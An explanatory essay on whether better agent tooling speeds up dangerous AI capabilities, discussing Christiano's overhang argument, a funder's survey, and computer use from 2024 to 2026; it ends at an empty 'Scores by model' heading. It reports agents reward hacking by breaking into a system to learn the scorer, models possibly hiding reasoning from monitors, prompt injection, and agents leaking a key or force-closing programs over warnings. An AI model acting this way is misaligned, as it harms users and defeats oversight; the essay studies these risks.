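# Does Better Tooling for AI Agents Speed Up Dangerous AI Capabilities?

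## What agent tooling is and how it could speed up dangerous capabilities

An AI agent is a language model joined to software, called agent tooling, that can act on a computer. The model chooses an action, such as running a command or clicking a button, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. This lets an agent write and test a program, search the web, fill in a form or probe another machine for weaknesses, while a chatbot without such software can only answer in text. Developers improve agents both by training better models and by improving the tooling around the models they already have.

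Some AI safety researchers worry about tooling because it costs little compared with training a new model and works on models that people already have. A dangerous capability is an ability that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as skilled hacking or the automation of AI research. People who build better tools for ordinary office work may unintentionally make such capabilities arrive sooner. Other researchers think the effect is small, or that it is better to have it early than late. Much of the disagreement is about how much of an agent's skill comes from the software rather than the model.

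### One task at a command line and on a screen

A language model takes in text, or text and images, and produces text. Anthropic writes in *How tool use works*, part of its documentation for the Claude models, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model writes a request in a fixed format, and a program outside the model, called the harness, executes it. The harness also runs the loop and manages the prompt (the text the model receives), the memory and the tools.

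Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, illustrate the loop with a small job: summarise a file called info.txt. The authors worked at METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities. At a command line, and then through the screen as a person would do it, the job runs roughly like this:

| Who acts | At the command line | Through the screen |
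|---|---|---|
| Harness | Sends the model the task and the description of a tool that runs commands | Sends the model the task and descriptions of tools for screenshots, clicks, scrolling and typing |
| Model | Writes a request to run `cat info.txt`, which prints the file | Writes a request for a screenshot |
| Harness | Runs the command, adds the file's text to the prompt, calls the model again | Captures the display, adds the image to the prompt, calls the model again |
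| Model | Writes the summary; with no tool request in the reply, the loop ends | Finds the file's icon in the image, writes a request to double-click at its coordinates and take a new screenshot |
| Harness | (finished) | Performs the double-click, captures the open file, calls the model again |
| Model | (finished) | Reads the text in the image, asks for a scroll if the file runs on, and at last writes the summary |

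The harness does more than the table shows. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, builds a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, the current folder, and then the user's request. The prompt presents each tool only as a name, a one-line description and some fields for the model to fill in. For the tool that runs commands, the fields include the command, the folder to run it in and a time limit. After every action, Codex adds the model's request for that action and the result to the end of the prompt, then sends the whole prompt to the model again.

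So the prompt keeps growing, but a model can take in only so much text at once. Past a certain length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version. The simplest METR agent dropped its oldest actions from the prompt. In both cases, the harness determines what the prompt still contains an hour into a job.

Some agents work through the screen, which developers call computer use. This lets them operate any program with a graphical interface, including old business software, but it requires extra work from the harness. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documentation lists 17 actions, including clicking, dragging, typing, zooming and waiting. The model gives click positions in the pixels of the screenshot it received, so a harness that shrinks screenshots to save space has to scale the positions back up before it moves the cursor. The model can also return several actions at once, such as a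 click, some typing and a new screenshot. The harness should then stop at the first failure, because text typed after a missed click goes into the wrong place.

### What belongs to the model and what to the tooling

The underlying model is the trained network as its developer delivers it, before anyone adds software around it. It already includes post-training, the stage after the first large run on text. The developer changes the network during this stage by fine-tuning it on chosen examples or by applying reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earned a reward. Agent tooling is what people can change without retraining the network, which includes the harness, the interfaces and the tools. A tool is any function the agent can call, such as a file editor or a search engine.

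The terms "scaffolding" and "harness" are used inconsistently. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" for the instructions, tool descriptions and output format, and "harness" for the loop that runs the agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms. It also notes that testing an agent tests the harness and the model together, so every score depends on both.

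Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do. Better tooling is one way to do this, and a better prompt is another. For example, Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes a click worked without checking. It recommends telling Claude to take a screenshot after each step and judge whether the step succeeded, which reduces the agent's failures without changing the underlying model.

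Developers train their models on particular tools, so some of a tool's value ends up in the model's weights. This blurs the distinction between model and tooling, which is clear in theory. For example, Anthropic publishes fixed definitions for tools that run commands, edit files and control a desktop. It recommends them over customers' own equivalents because it optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs with exactly those definitions, and Claude uses the equivalents less reliably.

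The habit can be as crude as repeating an action's old name. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) examines agents fine-tuned on recordings of successful runs. When the experimenters renamed the action "click" to "press" in a simulated web shop, the agents kept writing "click", even though the shop listed the valid actions and rejected every attempt. Models without that fine-tuning almost never made this mistake.

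Something similar happens in real programming work, which is a less artificial test than renaming a button. *DCAS* (2026) compares four openly available fine-tuned models of about 30 billion parameters in four harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source projects. Every model did worse in at least one harness it was not trained on, including one model trained on a mixture of formats. In the worst case, a model solved 49.7% of the bugs in one harness and 20.4% in another. By contrast, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) claims that the performance of DeepSeek's model holds up well across harnesses because its training data included varied tools and formats. This is a company's account of its own product, though it's quite possible that broad training does work when there is enough of it.

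Mu, Shen and Shu (2026) formalize the problem mathematically in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*. They post-trained a small model of 2 billion parameters on web tasks simple enough that they could compute the best possible behaviour exactly. When they then reversed the order of the fields in the description the model received, its success rate fell from 85.0% to 19.2%, even though the contents and the right decisions were unchanged.

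Their formula is J = C − M. J is the return the agent achieves, meaning task success less a penalty for straying from the original model's behaviour. C, the ceiling, is the best return that any model could reach in that harness. M, the mismatch, is what this particular model loses through its own poor decisions. Training in a fixed harness can only shrink M. A new harness moves both, so the change in return is

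(C₂ − C₁) − (M₂ − M₁),

and an unchanged model benefits only if the ceiling rises by more than the mismatch does. When Mu and colleagues let the agent make two clicks in one decision, the ceiling rose slightly and the mismatch rose about ten times as much, so the better tool made the agent worse. After further training with the tool, the agent beat both its old self and a copy that had received equal extra training without the tool. They found the same across nine changes of harness that had looked harmful at first and still left room for improvement. The seven that raised the ceiling all paid off after training, and the two that lowered it gained nothing.

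These are toy tasks and a tiny model. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) has a milder version of the pattern in programming. An improved harness added 2.0 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified for a model that had trained with the old harness, and 4.8 points for a model that had trained with the improved one. (Some of the 4.8 may reflect how badly the second model copes without its familiar tools.)

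If this holds more widely, nobody can cleanly divide an agent's score between the software and the model. A trial with an unchanged model measures what a tool adds today but can miss most of what it will add once a developer trains a model to use it. Because that later gain arrives with a new model, people will tend to credit the model for it.

### Five links from better tools to earlier danger

The argument that tooling speeds up dangerous capabilities is a bundle of five claims:

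1. Better tooling raises what today's models can do.
2. Some of that gain is in dangerous capabilities.
3. Useful agents bring in revenue and investment, which pay for stronger models.
4. Work on tools yields material for training the next models.
5. Agents speed up AI research itself.

The first two describe a level effect, a one-time rise in what existing models can do. The other three describe growth effects, a lasting rise in the speed at which new capabilities arrive. Suppose, for illustration, that model progress adds ten points a year on a test of hacking skill. A harness that adds five points once brings every later threshold forward by half a year. If tooling instead raises the pace to twelve points a year, a threshold 60 points away arrives after five years rather than six, and one 120 points away arrives two years early. In general, a one-time gain of *a* points at a pace of *g*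 points a year saves *a/g* years on every later threshold. Raising the pace from *g* to *h* saves *D/g − D/h* years on a threshold *D* points away, so the saving grows with the distance.

Even the half-year assumes that the harness still adds its five points to the next model, which it may not.

Evidence on the first link comes from running one model in several harnesses, on the same tasks and with the same budget. Mu and colleagues did this with an unchanged 9-billion-parameter model in five programming harnesses, and its success rate on a set of command-line tasks ranged from 47.9% to 64.1%. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, tested which parts of a harness help, using machine-learning competitions in which agents build and tune prediction programs. In the barest set-up, the model had to write a whole program without reading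 files or running code, guided only by error messages. Letting it do both was by far the largest improvement they measured. Adding search strategies, helper agents or teams of parallel agents brought no statistically significant further gain. With the frontier models tested, none of four elaborate harnesses published by other groups beat one plain session. With a smaller model, one of the four did better on average, but the difference was within the margin of error.

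Brilliantov and colleagues infer that post-training for programming now does what hand-built structure used to do. Gains in capability level from such structure are therefore temporary. But their result also suggests that tools matter, since the largest improvement came from one, the ability to run code.

Testing the second link requires making the same comparison on dangerous tasks. Kinniment and colleagues studied the danger of an agent that can earn money, buy computing power, install copies of itself and adapt when a plan fails. They built four agents from the GPT-4 and Claude models of 2023 and gave them 12 tasks. The agents had the same general-purpose tools, a command line and a text browser, for tasks as different as listing the day's most-read BBC articles and phishing a consenting student's university password. The agents managed only the easiest tasks. The researchers stressed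 that this put no upper limit on the risk from the models, because the same model could still be made into a more dangerous agent. Someone might fine-tune it on the dangerous tasks, or on harmless ones that happen to carry over. Developers might find better scaffolding and prompts. Or people might build custom tools and plug-ins that make websites and online services easier for a model to use.

Fine-tuning changes the network, so it falls outside tooling. The other two routes need no retraining, and much of the work on them would be ordinary product development. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that anyone judging a planned training run should consider the most powerful agents that people might later build from the resulting model, including with future advances in fine-tuning and scaffolding. The case for a link between tooling and dangerous capabilities would be weaker if evidence showed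 that tools help a good deal with harmless work but hardly at all with hacking or AI research. That would be a little surprising for tools as general as a command line.

Revenue and investment are harder to assess. Company accounts could show how much income comes from agents and whether spending on computing power follows it. They can't show how much the same companies would have raised on chatbots alone, and the third link depends on how much more they raised because of agents.

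The fourth link works through training. As Hugging Face explains, the harness runs many agent loops in parallel during training and feeds the results back to update the model. A company that builds a good harness for its customers has therefore also built a training tool, and practice tasks and recordings of successful runs are useful in the same way. Researchers could test this link by training two otherwise equal models, one with such material and one without, and then trying both on unfamiliar tools. The agents that kept writing "click" suggest that this training partly instils habits. The link is also a growth effect only if work on tools keeps supplying new material, since a single batch improves a single generation of models.

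The useful evidence on whether agents speed up AI research would be timed trials of researchers working with and without them, and then a visible change in the trend of model progress. Counts of agent-written code are weaker evidence, because research also depends on having enough computing power and choosing the right experiments.

People who doubt the argument, or who think acceleration of this kind worth accepting, have four replies:

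- The gain would have come anyway, because so many developers want useful agents that one group's restraint changes little.
- Building tools now uses up an overhang (ability that existing models could show with little further work), so less of it can appear suddenly later; the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made this case in 2023.
- Good tooling improves measurement, since a test with a poor harness understates what a model can do.
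- The whole effect is small beside progress in the models themselves.

The replies address different parts of the argument. People who make the measurement reply accept all five links but argue that tooling also has a benefit to weigh against them. The overhang reply is strongest if tooling provides only a one-time gain in capability, because a gain that arrives early can't arrive later as a shock. If tooling also contributes to revenue, training and research, using up today's overhang brings the next model sooner, and defenders of the reply then have to show that the smoother path is worth the lost time.

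## Paul Christiano's 2023 argument and two disputes over acting on it

The case for using up an overhang early comes largely from an essay on a narrower subject, how much METR should share about the agents it was testing. METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded, and in 2023 the team asked him to set out his views publicly. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, argued for sharing the tasks, the results, the agents' strengths and weaknesses, and even small improvements in agent design that are hard to separate from the results. At about that time, the team published a report by Kinniment and colleagues that left out transcripts and the details of its agents. Christiano thought the team should eventually release that kind of material too.

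Other developers could use such details to build better agents. Christiano thought the benefits of public understanding outweighed the harm from faster progress by a factor of five to ten, which he called a wild guess. More relevant to tooling, he also argued that progress in agents is less worrying than progress in the underlying models.

### Why better agents might be safer

Christiano had in mind agents like AutoGPT, an early program that gave a language model a goal and had it work towards that goal in written steps. He thought such an agent was safer than a larger model that does the same job equally well with no visible steps. At each step, the agent's model predicts what a person would approve of, so it would tend to avoid plans that people would find unacceptable. The agent also doesn't need a measurable goal, which leaves little room for reward hacking, where a model gets a high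 score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. People can also read what passes between the steps and intervene.

An agent with better tooling can reach the same level of skill with a weaker model. This mattered to Christiano because of deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well in training while holding other aims that it would act on later. He tied this risk to the complexity of whatever the developer trains end to end, as a single unit judged on its final results. If people design the connections between the parts by hand, each trained part can stay smaller.

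His other argument was about timing. If companies spend billions of dollars on larger models and only millions on agents, cheap improvements to agents will go unmade. Once agents look profitable, companies will invest more and developers will make those improvements in a rush. Christiano called this "dry tinder". He argued that spending more on agents now would use up the easy improvements earlier and slow the progress of agents later, when it matters more.

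He reasoned the same way about AI as a whole. He thought the risk today would be lower if humanity had trained GPT-4 for $250 million in 2012, with worse computers and a larger research community. Further progress would have been harder, and easier to regulate, because nobody could have kept multiplying their spending for long.

Christiano tentatively guessed that the net effect of better agents was positive, but he was ambivalent because they would also draw investment into AI generally and leave less time to prepare. He said he would hesitate to speed up agents deliberately for the sake of safety, and he strongly discouraged anyone else from trying. Capabilities researchers were already looking for the same improvements, so a safety researcher who joined them would achieve very little.

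### What one day of acceleration costs

Christiano put rough numbers on the timing argument. If better agents bring AI progress forward by one day now, slower progress later cancels a fraction *c* of that day, because developers have fewer easy improvements left to find. He guessed that *c* was 0.5 and was sympathetic to anything from 0 to 0.9.

A later day may also be worth more than a present one, by a factor of *m*. For technical safety work, Christiano guessed that *m* is about 2, and in many cases much more, because many more people will be working on the problem and they will be able to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones. For policy, he thought a day in 2023 was already worth well over two days a few years earlier, and he expected the value of a day to double several more times.

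The trade gives up one present day and gets back *c* later days, so its net value in present days is

c × m − 1.

At his central guesses this is 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, which is why he called the sign ambiguous. At *c* = 0.9 it is +0.8, and at *c* = 0 it is −1. The result is zero when *c* = 1/*m*. The middle column below uses his value for *m*, and the other columns show how much the result depends on it.

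| Part of the day returned (c) | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.5 | −2 | −3 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

Even where the table shows a gain, dangerous capabilities arrive 1 − *c* days sooner for each day of acceleration, or half a day sooner at *c* = 0.5. So the argument is that better tooling does speed things up, but the time lost matters less than the time saved.

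The formula also leaves out the supposed safety advantage of agents. Christiano said he would be ambivalent about speeding up agents even without this advantage, and it tipped his guess towards positive.

For a pure level effect, such as the earlier hacking test example, *c* is 0. If other developers would have found the same gain before the threshold anyway, *c* is 1 and the date doesn't move. Revenue, training data and help with AI research lower *c* because they also speed up later progress.

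The top row of the table comes from a footnote in which Christiano pointed out that *c* must average zero over all forms of progress, since speeding up everything by one day brings the end forward by exactly one day. *c* is positive for areas with little investment, because they can expand easily later, and negative for areas with heavy investment. He thought *c* was probably above zero for software and well below zero for computing hardware.

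The guess of 0.5 had little data behind it. In another forum discussion that year, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies trends in technology, said that in preliminary, unpublished work on past advances in AI and other fields, large advances did not seem to slow later progress. The researcher still thought Christiano was probably right, but the same pattern in agent work would put *c* close to zero.

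Another problem is that the stock of easy improvements may not be fixed. A commenter on the essay pointed out that people who work on agents now will be better at building them when stronger models arrive. In a different thread, someone argued that scaffolding gives a series of gains, because a design that fails with a weak model may work with a strong one. Each new model would then bring a new overhang that nobody could have used up in advance. The experiments by Mu and colleagues fit this view, since their more powerful tool hurt the agent's performance until the model had trained with it.

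### Is there still an overhang?

Christiano's timing argument depends on agents being neglected. By 2025, programming agents were major commercial products and no longer neglected. But a field can attract a lot of money and still leave much undiscovered. Forum users argued about this in response to *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* (2025), a post by a researcher who had studied open models at the AI company Conjecture.

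The author blames competition, which leads companies to start on the next model long before they have learned what the current one can do. When GPT-3 came out, nobody knew about most of the things people have since got it to do, and the author expects the same of today's models. A company that promises to stop at a certain capability could therefore discover that capability late, when the model's untapped abilities already go well beyond it. A pause in training might not stop progress either, because people would keep finding better ways to use existing models.

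Several commenters thought this was exaggerated. One believed the overhang had shrunk or stayed the same since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning now brings out most of the capability that is easy to reach, at least on tasks like those used in training. Using far more computing power on each task might still show what models would do 6 to 12 months later, but it would cost much more. Another commenter saw no substantial overhang because, in their experience, models failed at difficult bugs and unfamiliar code for lack of intelligence, which no harness would fix. The author replied that people had learned a great deal about using models in three years and would learn more in the next three, so one person's failure to think of an example was weak evidence.

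A commenter noted that Claude 4 Opus scored 67% on SWE-bench with only a command line and 74% with a better set-up. That seven-point gain is useful, but it doesn't suggest that the model had much untapped capability. METR worked hard on agents for its own tests and beat many of the commercial harnesses of the time, but it gained less than it would have by waiting six months for AI companies to improve their post-training.

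These results come from programming or similar work. Other kinds of work had received much less attention. Anthropic had let Claude run a small business and thought that better prompts and easier-to-use tools could fix many of its failures. One commenter guessed that the harness for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had taken at least ten times as much labour as the harnesses in such experiments. Another objected that models are worse at operating a screen than at programming, so more mistakes there don't prove that the tooling is poor. The tooling could be poor and the models worse, since companies had also trained their models less to operate a screen.

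So the overhang from tools alone looks small in programming and uncertain elsewhere. Brilliantov and colleagues' 2026 result supports this, since no elaborate harness beat one plain session with a frontier model. A small overhang weakens the fear that a better harness will suddenly reveal dangerous skills, but it weakens Christiano's case for early work just as much, because there is less overhang to use up. By the reasoning in his footnote, heavy investment should also have lowered *c*. If *c* is now 0.2 for programming agents and *m* is still 2, each day of acceleration causes a net loss of 0.6 days.

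Post-training may offer more untapped capability than tooling does. One of the sceptics about harnesses took the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before they answer, as a sign that there had been an overhang in post-training. Better tools can't use up that overhang, because developers have to train the model further to reach it.

The value of *m* has probably changed too. Christiano wanted to exchange days in 2023 for later days when AI systems would be powerful enough to study closely and worrying enough to make governments act. As those days get closer, the exchange gains less. When *m* falls to 1, the exchange breaks even only if each day lost now is fully regained later. Someone who thinks the most valuable days are still years away can keep a higher *m*, but that view is harder to defend in 2026 than it was in 2023.

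### Did agents stay readable?

The safety advantage depended on people designing the steps. One commenter objected that developers would soon train agents end to end, with reinforcement learning in complicated environments, because that was the fastest way to make them work. Such agents would do more of their planning internally, where it is hard to audit. Christiano guessed that end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference. He offered to bet that models would benefit more and more from reasoning in writing and from using tools.

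He was right that tools would matter, since letting a model run code produced a large gain. But the commenter better predicted how developers would build agents. According to a participant in the overhang debate, by 2025 xAI had used about as much computing power on reinforcement learning for its model Grok 4 as on the first stage of the model's training.

People can still read an agent's commands, and often its written reasoning. But training now shapes those steps, so they may not show what drives the model's choices. Forum users disagree about how much this matters. One argued that current models are bad at chaining several inferences together without writing them down, so a complicated plan should be visible in the text. The commenter who had predicted end-to-end training answered that models can learn to hide reasoning in innocent-looking text if training pushes them towards it, and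 that DeepSeek's models already wrote some strange things in their reasoning.

Christiano also thought that agents might reach human-level usefulness before any serious reward hacking appeared, because nobody had to give them a measurable goal. Reinforcement learning usually supplies one, such as whether a program passes its tests. People disagree about when an agent counts as that useful, so it's hard to say whether events came in the order he expected. But serious reward hacking has since appeared. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test in July 2026, and METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked.

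This removes much of the safety advantage. Christiano compared a weak model in a good harness with a strong model on its own. If developers improve the harness and then train a strong model end to end to use it, the harness no longer substitutes for a stronger model. The timing argument can still hold without this advantage, but at his central guesses the benefit from timing was exactly zero.

### Funding tests of agents

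In 2023, Ajeya Cotra had to decide whether to act on arguments like these. She worked at Open Philanthropy, a funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, and wanted to pay researchers to measure what agents could do in the real world. She expected the research to shorten the time until superhuman AI. But she also thought that if superhuman AI was close, the research would convince people of that, and that it would make possible a system of precautions tied to what models can do.

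Cotra was worried about the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each launch a project alone, the most optimistic of them decides whether it happens, even if most of the others think it would be harmful. So she asked 47 fairly senior people who worked full-time on the risk of an AI catastrophe whether the project would do more good than harm. Cotra (2023) reports in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* that 30 replied. Eleven were positive, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative.

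Many had reservations that the totals don't show. When asked for their first instinct, 16 liked the idea and 11 felt torn. Nate Soares answered "no idea". He feared that tests would give a false sense of security, and he saw no workable plan for what to do once they revealed a dangerous capability. Oliver Habryka leaned positive, as long as the money didn't fund much research on making models more agentic. Fine-tuning runs under about $1 million seemed fine to him, but a $5 million run to train frontier models on many game environments seemed bad.

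A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum said that an independent party should have designed and run the survey. Cotra chose the 47 people herself, her email began with "I want to launch", and the replies were not anonymous. She also had great influence over funding in the field, so a researcher who hoped for a grant one day had a reason to be agreeable.

This criticism is fair, but it affects some findings more than others. Non-response alone can't overturn the result, because 25 of 47 would still be a majority even if all 17 non-respondents had been opposed. But pressure on those who did answer could have turned a "no idea" into a "lean positive", and no calculation can correct for that. Christiano was among the respondents, and Cotra disclosed that they were married and that his organisation's testing team therefore could not apply. In any case, the survey shows support for measuring agents,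 but respondents weren't asked whether it was good to build better ones.

The difference is hard to maintain in practice because a good test needs a good agent. One participant in the 2025 overhang debate argued that groups like METR either fail to bring out what a model can do, which creates false confidence, or improve agents in public. False confidence is a real danger. The concern about improving agents in public is weaker if harnesses add as little as the figures in that debate suggest, since a simple agent may then be good enough for the test.

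Open Philanthropy's call for proposals required each project to produce a set of tasks and the results of at least one agent on them. Researchers could improve an agent's design along the way, but Open Philanthropy excluded proposals whose main aim was to improve agent design. It made $25 million in grants before closing the call in July 2024.

*Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that two of the grants went to professors who were developing agents themselves. Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University had co-founded All Hands AI, whose main project was OpenDevin, an open-source agent for software development. Someone in the discussion thought Neubig's grant seemed to pay for OpenDevin directly.

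The funder's description doesn't support that. Open Philanthropy's *Carnegie Mellon University Benchmark for Web-Based Tasks* describes the $547,452 as funding for a test of how well language models do web-based work from the jobs of software engineers, managers and accountants, and doesn't mention OpenDevin. The other grant gave $1,045,620 to a project led by Karthik Narasimhan to test agents on software engineering, according to Open Philanthropy's *Princeton University Software Engineering LLM Benchmark*.

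An indirect benefit to OpenDevin is more plausible, because Neubig's team needed an agent to test and a researcher who builds agents may well use his own. When the funder presented the call, Max Nadeau said researchers would put some effort into making a capable agent but that most of the work should go into measurement.

A test can also speed up research by giving developers something to aim at. Owen Cotton-Barratt raised this in his answer on the forum, but thought that without such a test, developers would probably have used another target of similar quality, while the public would have lost a source of information. That is a good reason to treat tests differently from tools. He was still mildly sceptical of the grants because he suspected most such projects turn out underwhelming.

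The information may also become less valuable over time. *Measuring is not enough anymore* questions whether measuring general capabilities is still a good way to reduce the risk, and proposes that organisations such as METR shift some of their effort to other work. Christiano expected something similar in 2023. He thought that most of the near-term risk came from the world being taken by surprise, and that dangerous capabilities would become more obvious later.

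### Building a tool like Cursor

A later thread on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, was about tools with no research purpose. A programmer wanted to build a competitor to Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent, because it sounded fun and there seemed to be easy improvements to make. The programmer also preferred "not destroying the world" and asked what others thought.

The post listed some considerations in favour:

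- Better scaffolding reduces the overhang, which helps AI companies notice when a model has reached a level at which their own safety policies require stronger precautions.
- The tool would be specific to programming. It might keep track of which functions the agent had already looked at, or tell it how to write good tests, but it wouldn't help a model learn in general or act alone for long periods.
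- Anthropic was encouraging people to build scaffolding. The programmer found this more confusing than reassuring, having expected the company not to want others to advance capabilities.

The post countered that people can always find reasons to advance capabilities, and that this project needed a strong justification because it wasn't even a safety project.

One commenter was avoiding such work altogether because they suspected that scaffolding might be most of what separated existing models from superintelligent agents. They imagined a model at the level of o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, that could bring any information on a computer into its prompt, use every program and store what it learned, and that had been trained to do all this. Such a model might be able to improve itself slowly, though perhaps at a prohibitive cost. The programmer replied that a command line with full permissions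 already provides most of that, and that models instead lacked skill in AI research. The commenter wasn't convinced, because a lot of useful research might consist of running obvious experiments that nobody had tried yet.

Another commenter thought the tool would do harm simply by making it more profitable to train better models. The programmer also suggested keeping the code closed and forbidding customers from using the tool for machine-learning work.

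The objection about profit seems the strongest of these, because it describes a growth effect and applies however narrow the tool is. It is a weak argument to say that a programming tool is safe because it only does programming, since much of AI research is programming. Banning its use for machine-learning work would help if the builder could enforce the ban, but it wouldn't address the profits. The seven-point difference on SWE-bench is evidence against the idea that scaffolding accounts for most of the gap.

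The commenter stayed away for fear of closing the gap, but Christiano would draw the opposite conclusion. He wrote that if existing models could already be transformative with the right agent design, the most important thing would be to notice this and slow down progress on stronger models. How people find out matters, because a testing group can discover that a harness makes a model far more dangerous and warn others without selling the harness, while a company that sells it gives everyone the capability along with the warning.

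Tool builders usually defend their work by saying that someone else would build the same tool anyway, and there is good evidence for this. Christiano noted that within two months of GPT-3's release, several people had independently discovered chain of thought, which means having a model reason in writing. Developers also independently invented tools like AutoGPT, which became popular before they worked well. In a related discussion about starting a lab to study scaffolding, a commenter pointed out that companies were already investing hundreds of millions of dollars in agents, so one more group was unlikely to find anything dangerous that the others would miss.

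But a tool that someone would have built anyway can still arrive earlier because of one builder. If that builder brings progress forward by *d* days, the net value is

d × (c × m − 1).

A small *d* makes the result small without changing its sign. If *c* is 0.2 and *m* is 2, a builder who brings progress forward by two days does a net 1.2 days of harm, and one who brings it forward by an hour does about 36 minutes of harm. A thousand builders could each excuse their work because it brings progress forward by only an hour, but together they would bring it forward by about six weeks if none of their work overlapped. Much of it would overlap, so the true total would be lower.

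The defence that a tool makes no difference applies to its benefits as well as its harms. A builder who relies on it can't also claim that the tool reduces the overhang, which was the first reason on the programmer's list. This is consistent with Christiano's own advice against speeding up agents for safety's sake.

The strength of the defence depends on the project. A new competitor to Cursor would mostly take customers from similar products, so its *d* is probably tiny. The defence is much weaker for a builder with an original method that rivals would take a year to find, particularly if the builder publishes it. It also fails when competitors act on what they expect each other to do. Another commenter on Christiano's essay warned that several large companies could each build something dangerous only because they expect the others to, in which case "it would be built anyway" is true only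 because they all believe it.

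## Computer use from 2024 to 2026

In October 2024, Anthropic released an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer through its screen. It explained that it preferred to introduce this skill while its models were still weak, a version of the argument that introducing capabilities early is safer. Results from the next two years make it possible to check that reasoning and, at least on office tasks, to make a rough estimate of how many months of model progress a good harness was equivalent to.

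### How Claude learned to click

Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* explains that to click in the right place, Claude had to learn to count how many pixels across and down to move the cursor. Language models are bad at this without training, much as they are bad at counting the letters in a word. Anthropic trained Claude on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, without internet access. The researchers were surprised by how quickly the skill carried over to other software.

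The result was usable but clumsy. Claude couldn't yet drag or zoom. It saw the screen as a series of screenshots, so it missed notifications that appeared only between them. While Anthropic was filming demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost the footage. In another session, it left a programming task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

Anthropic described the release as a change of approach, because developers had previously built special tools for the model and could now make it fit the tools people already use. That moves part of the work from building tools to training the model.

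Anthropic measured the skill on OSWorld, which became the standard test of computer use. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has 369 tasks on a Linux desktop with ordinary programs such as Chrome, the LibreOffice spreadsheet and the image editor GIMP. Each task starts on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the test software can reset to the same state every time. When the agent stops, a script checks the result, such as whether Amazon's cookies are gone or the new table has the right figures. Thirty of the tasks are impossible, and an agent passes those by reporting that it can't do them.

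The human baseline of 72.36% reflects the performance of capable beginners. They were computer science students with basic computer skills who had never seen the tasks or the software, and they took a median of just under two minutes per task. The best model in the original paper scored 12.24% using an accessibility tree, a text list of the buttons and fields on the screen with their positions. No model in the paper scored above 5.8% from screenshots alone. Claude later scored 14.9% from screenshots, compared with 7.7% for the next-best screenshot-only model.

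### Was it safer to release early?

Anthropic assigns its models an AI Safety Level based on how strict their safeguards must be. It tested the updated Claude and kept it at Level 2, because computer use mainly makes it easier for a model to apply skills it already has. Models that need Level 3 or 4 safeguards could present catastrophic risks, which computer use might increase. Anthropic judged it better to introduce computer use earlier and address its safety problems then than to add it for the first time to a much more dangerous model. This resembles Christiano's case for using up an overhang early, but Anthropic hoped to gain experience with safeguards rather than to slow later progress.

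The main problem Anthropic had identified by launch was prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material the model will read. An agent booking a hotel might find an instruction on a web page to forward the user's emails, and treat it as part of the task. Any text on the screen can carry such an attack. Anthropic asked customers to take precautions and built classifiers, programs that flag suspicious activity. With a US election two weeks away, it also steered Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and dealing with government websites.

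Progress against prompt injection is hard to judge from what Anthropic published with later models. Anthropic's February 2026 announcement, *Claude Sonnet 4.6*, claims a major improvement in resistance over Sonnet 4.5 but gives no figures. If the claim is right, there was still a lot left to fix in Sonnet 4.5, which came out almost a year after the first release of computer use.

OpenAI has published figures on the broader question of how often agents cause harm when a task tempts them to misbehave. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 model, reports that Astra failed 2.4% of an internal set of such computer-use tasks, compared with 22.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The older model's figure fell to 4.3% when OpenAI added AutoReview, which checks the agent's actions from outside the model, so tooling alone removed about four-fifths of the failures. OpenAI wrote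 and ran the test, so the size of the improvement needs outside confirmation, but the result is a reminder that a harness can make an agent safer as well as more capable.

Outside researchers found plenty of careless behaviour in models from earlier in 2026. The XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, which maintains the OSWorld test, describes several cases in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), its paper on a harder successor. One agent published a programming project with a secret key still in it. Another noticed that the computer had 398 megabytes of disk space left and downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway, filling the disk. A third kept force-closing LibreOffice to get past an unexpected prompt, ignoring warnings about unsaved documents.

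Safeguards probably improved, but it's much less clear that the early release caused the improvement. Agents that read web pages as plain text also face prompt injection, so developers would have encountered the problem even without agents that use screenshots. The head start was also short, since Anthropic first applied Level 3 safeguards in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4, seven months after the release. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) announced a rival model in January 2025, three months after Claude's, so Anthropic could not have kept computer use from the public for long by waiting. Seven months of experience with real users is a modest benefit, and Anthropic would have to weigh it against any effect the release had in speeding up its competitors.

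### Scores by model

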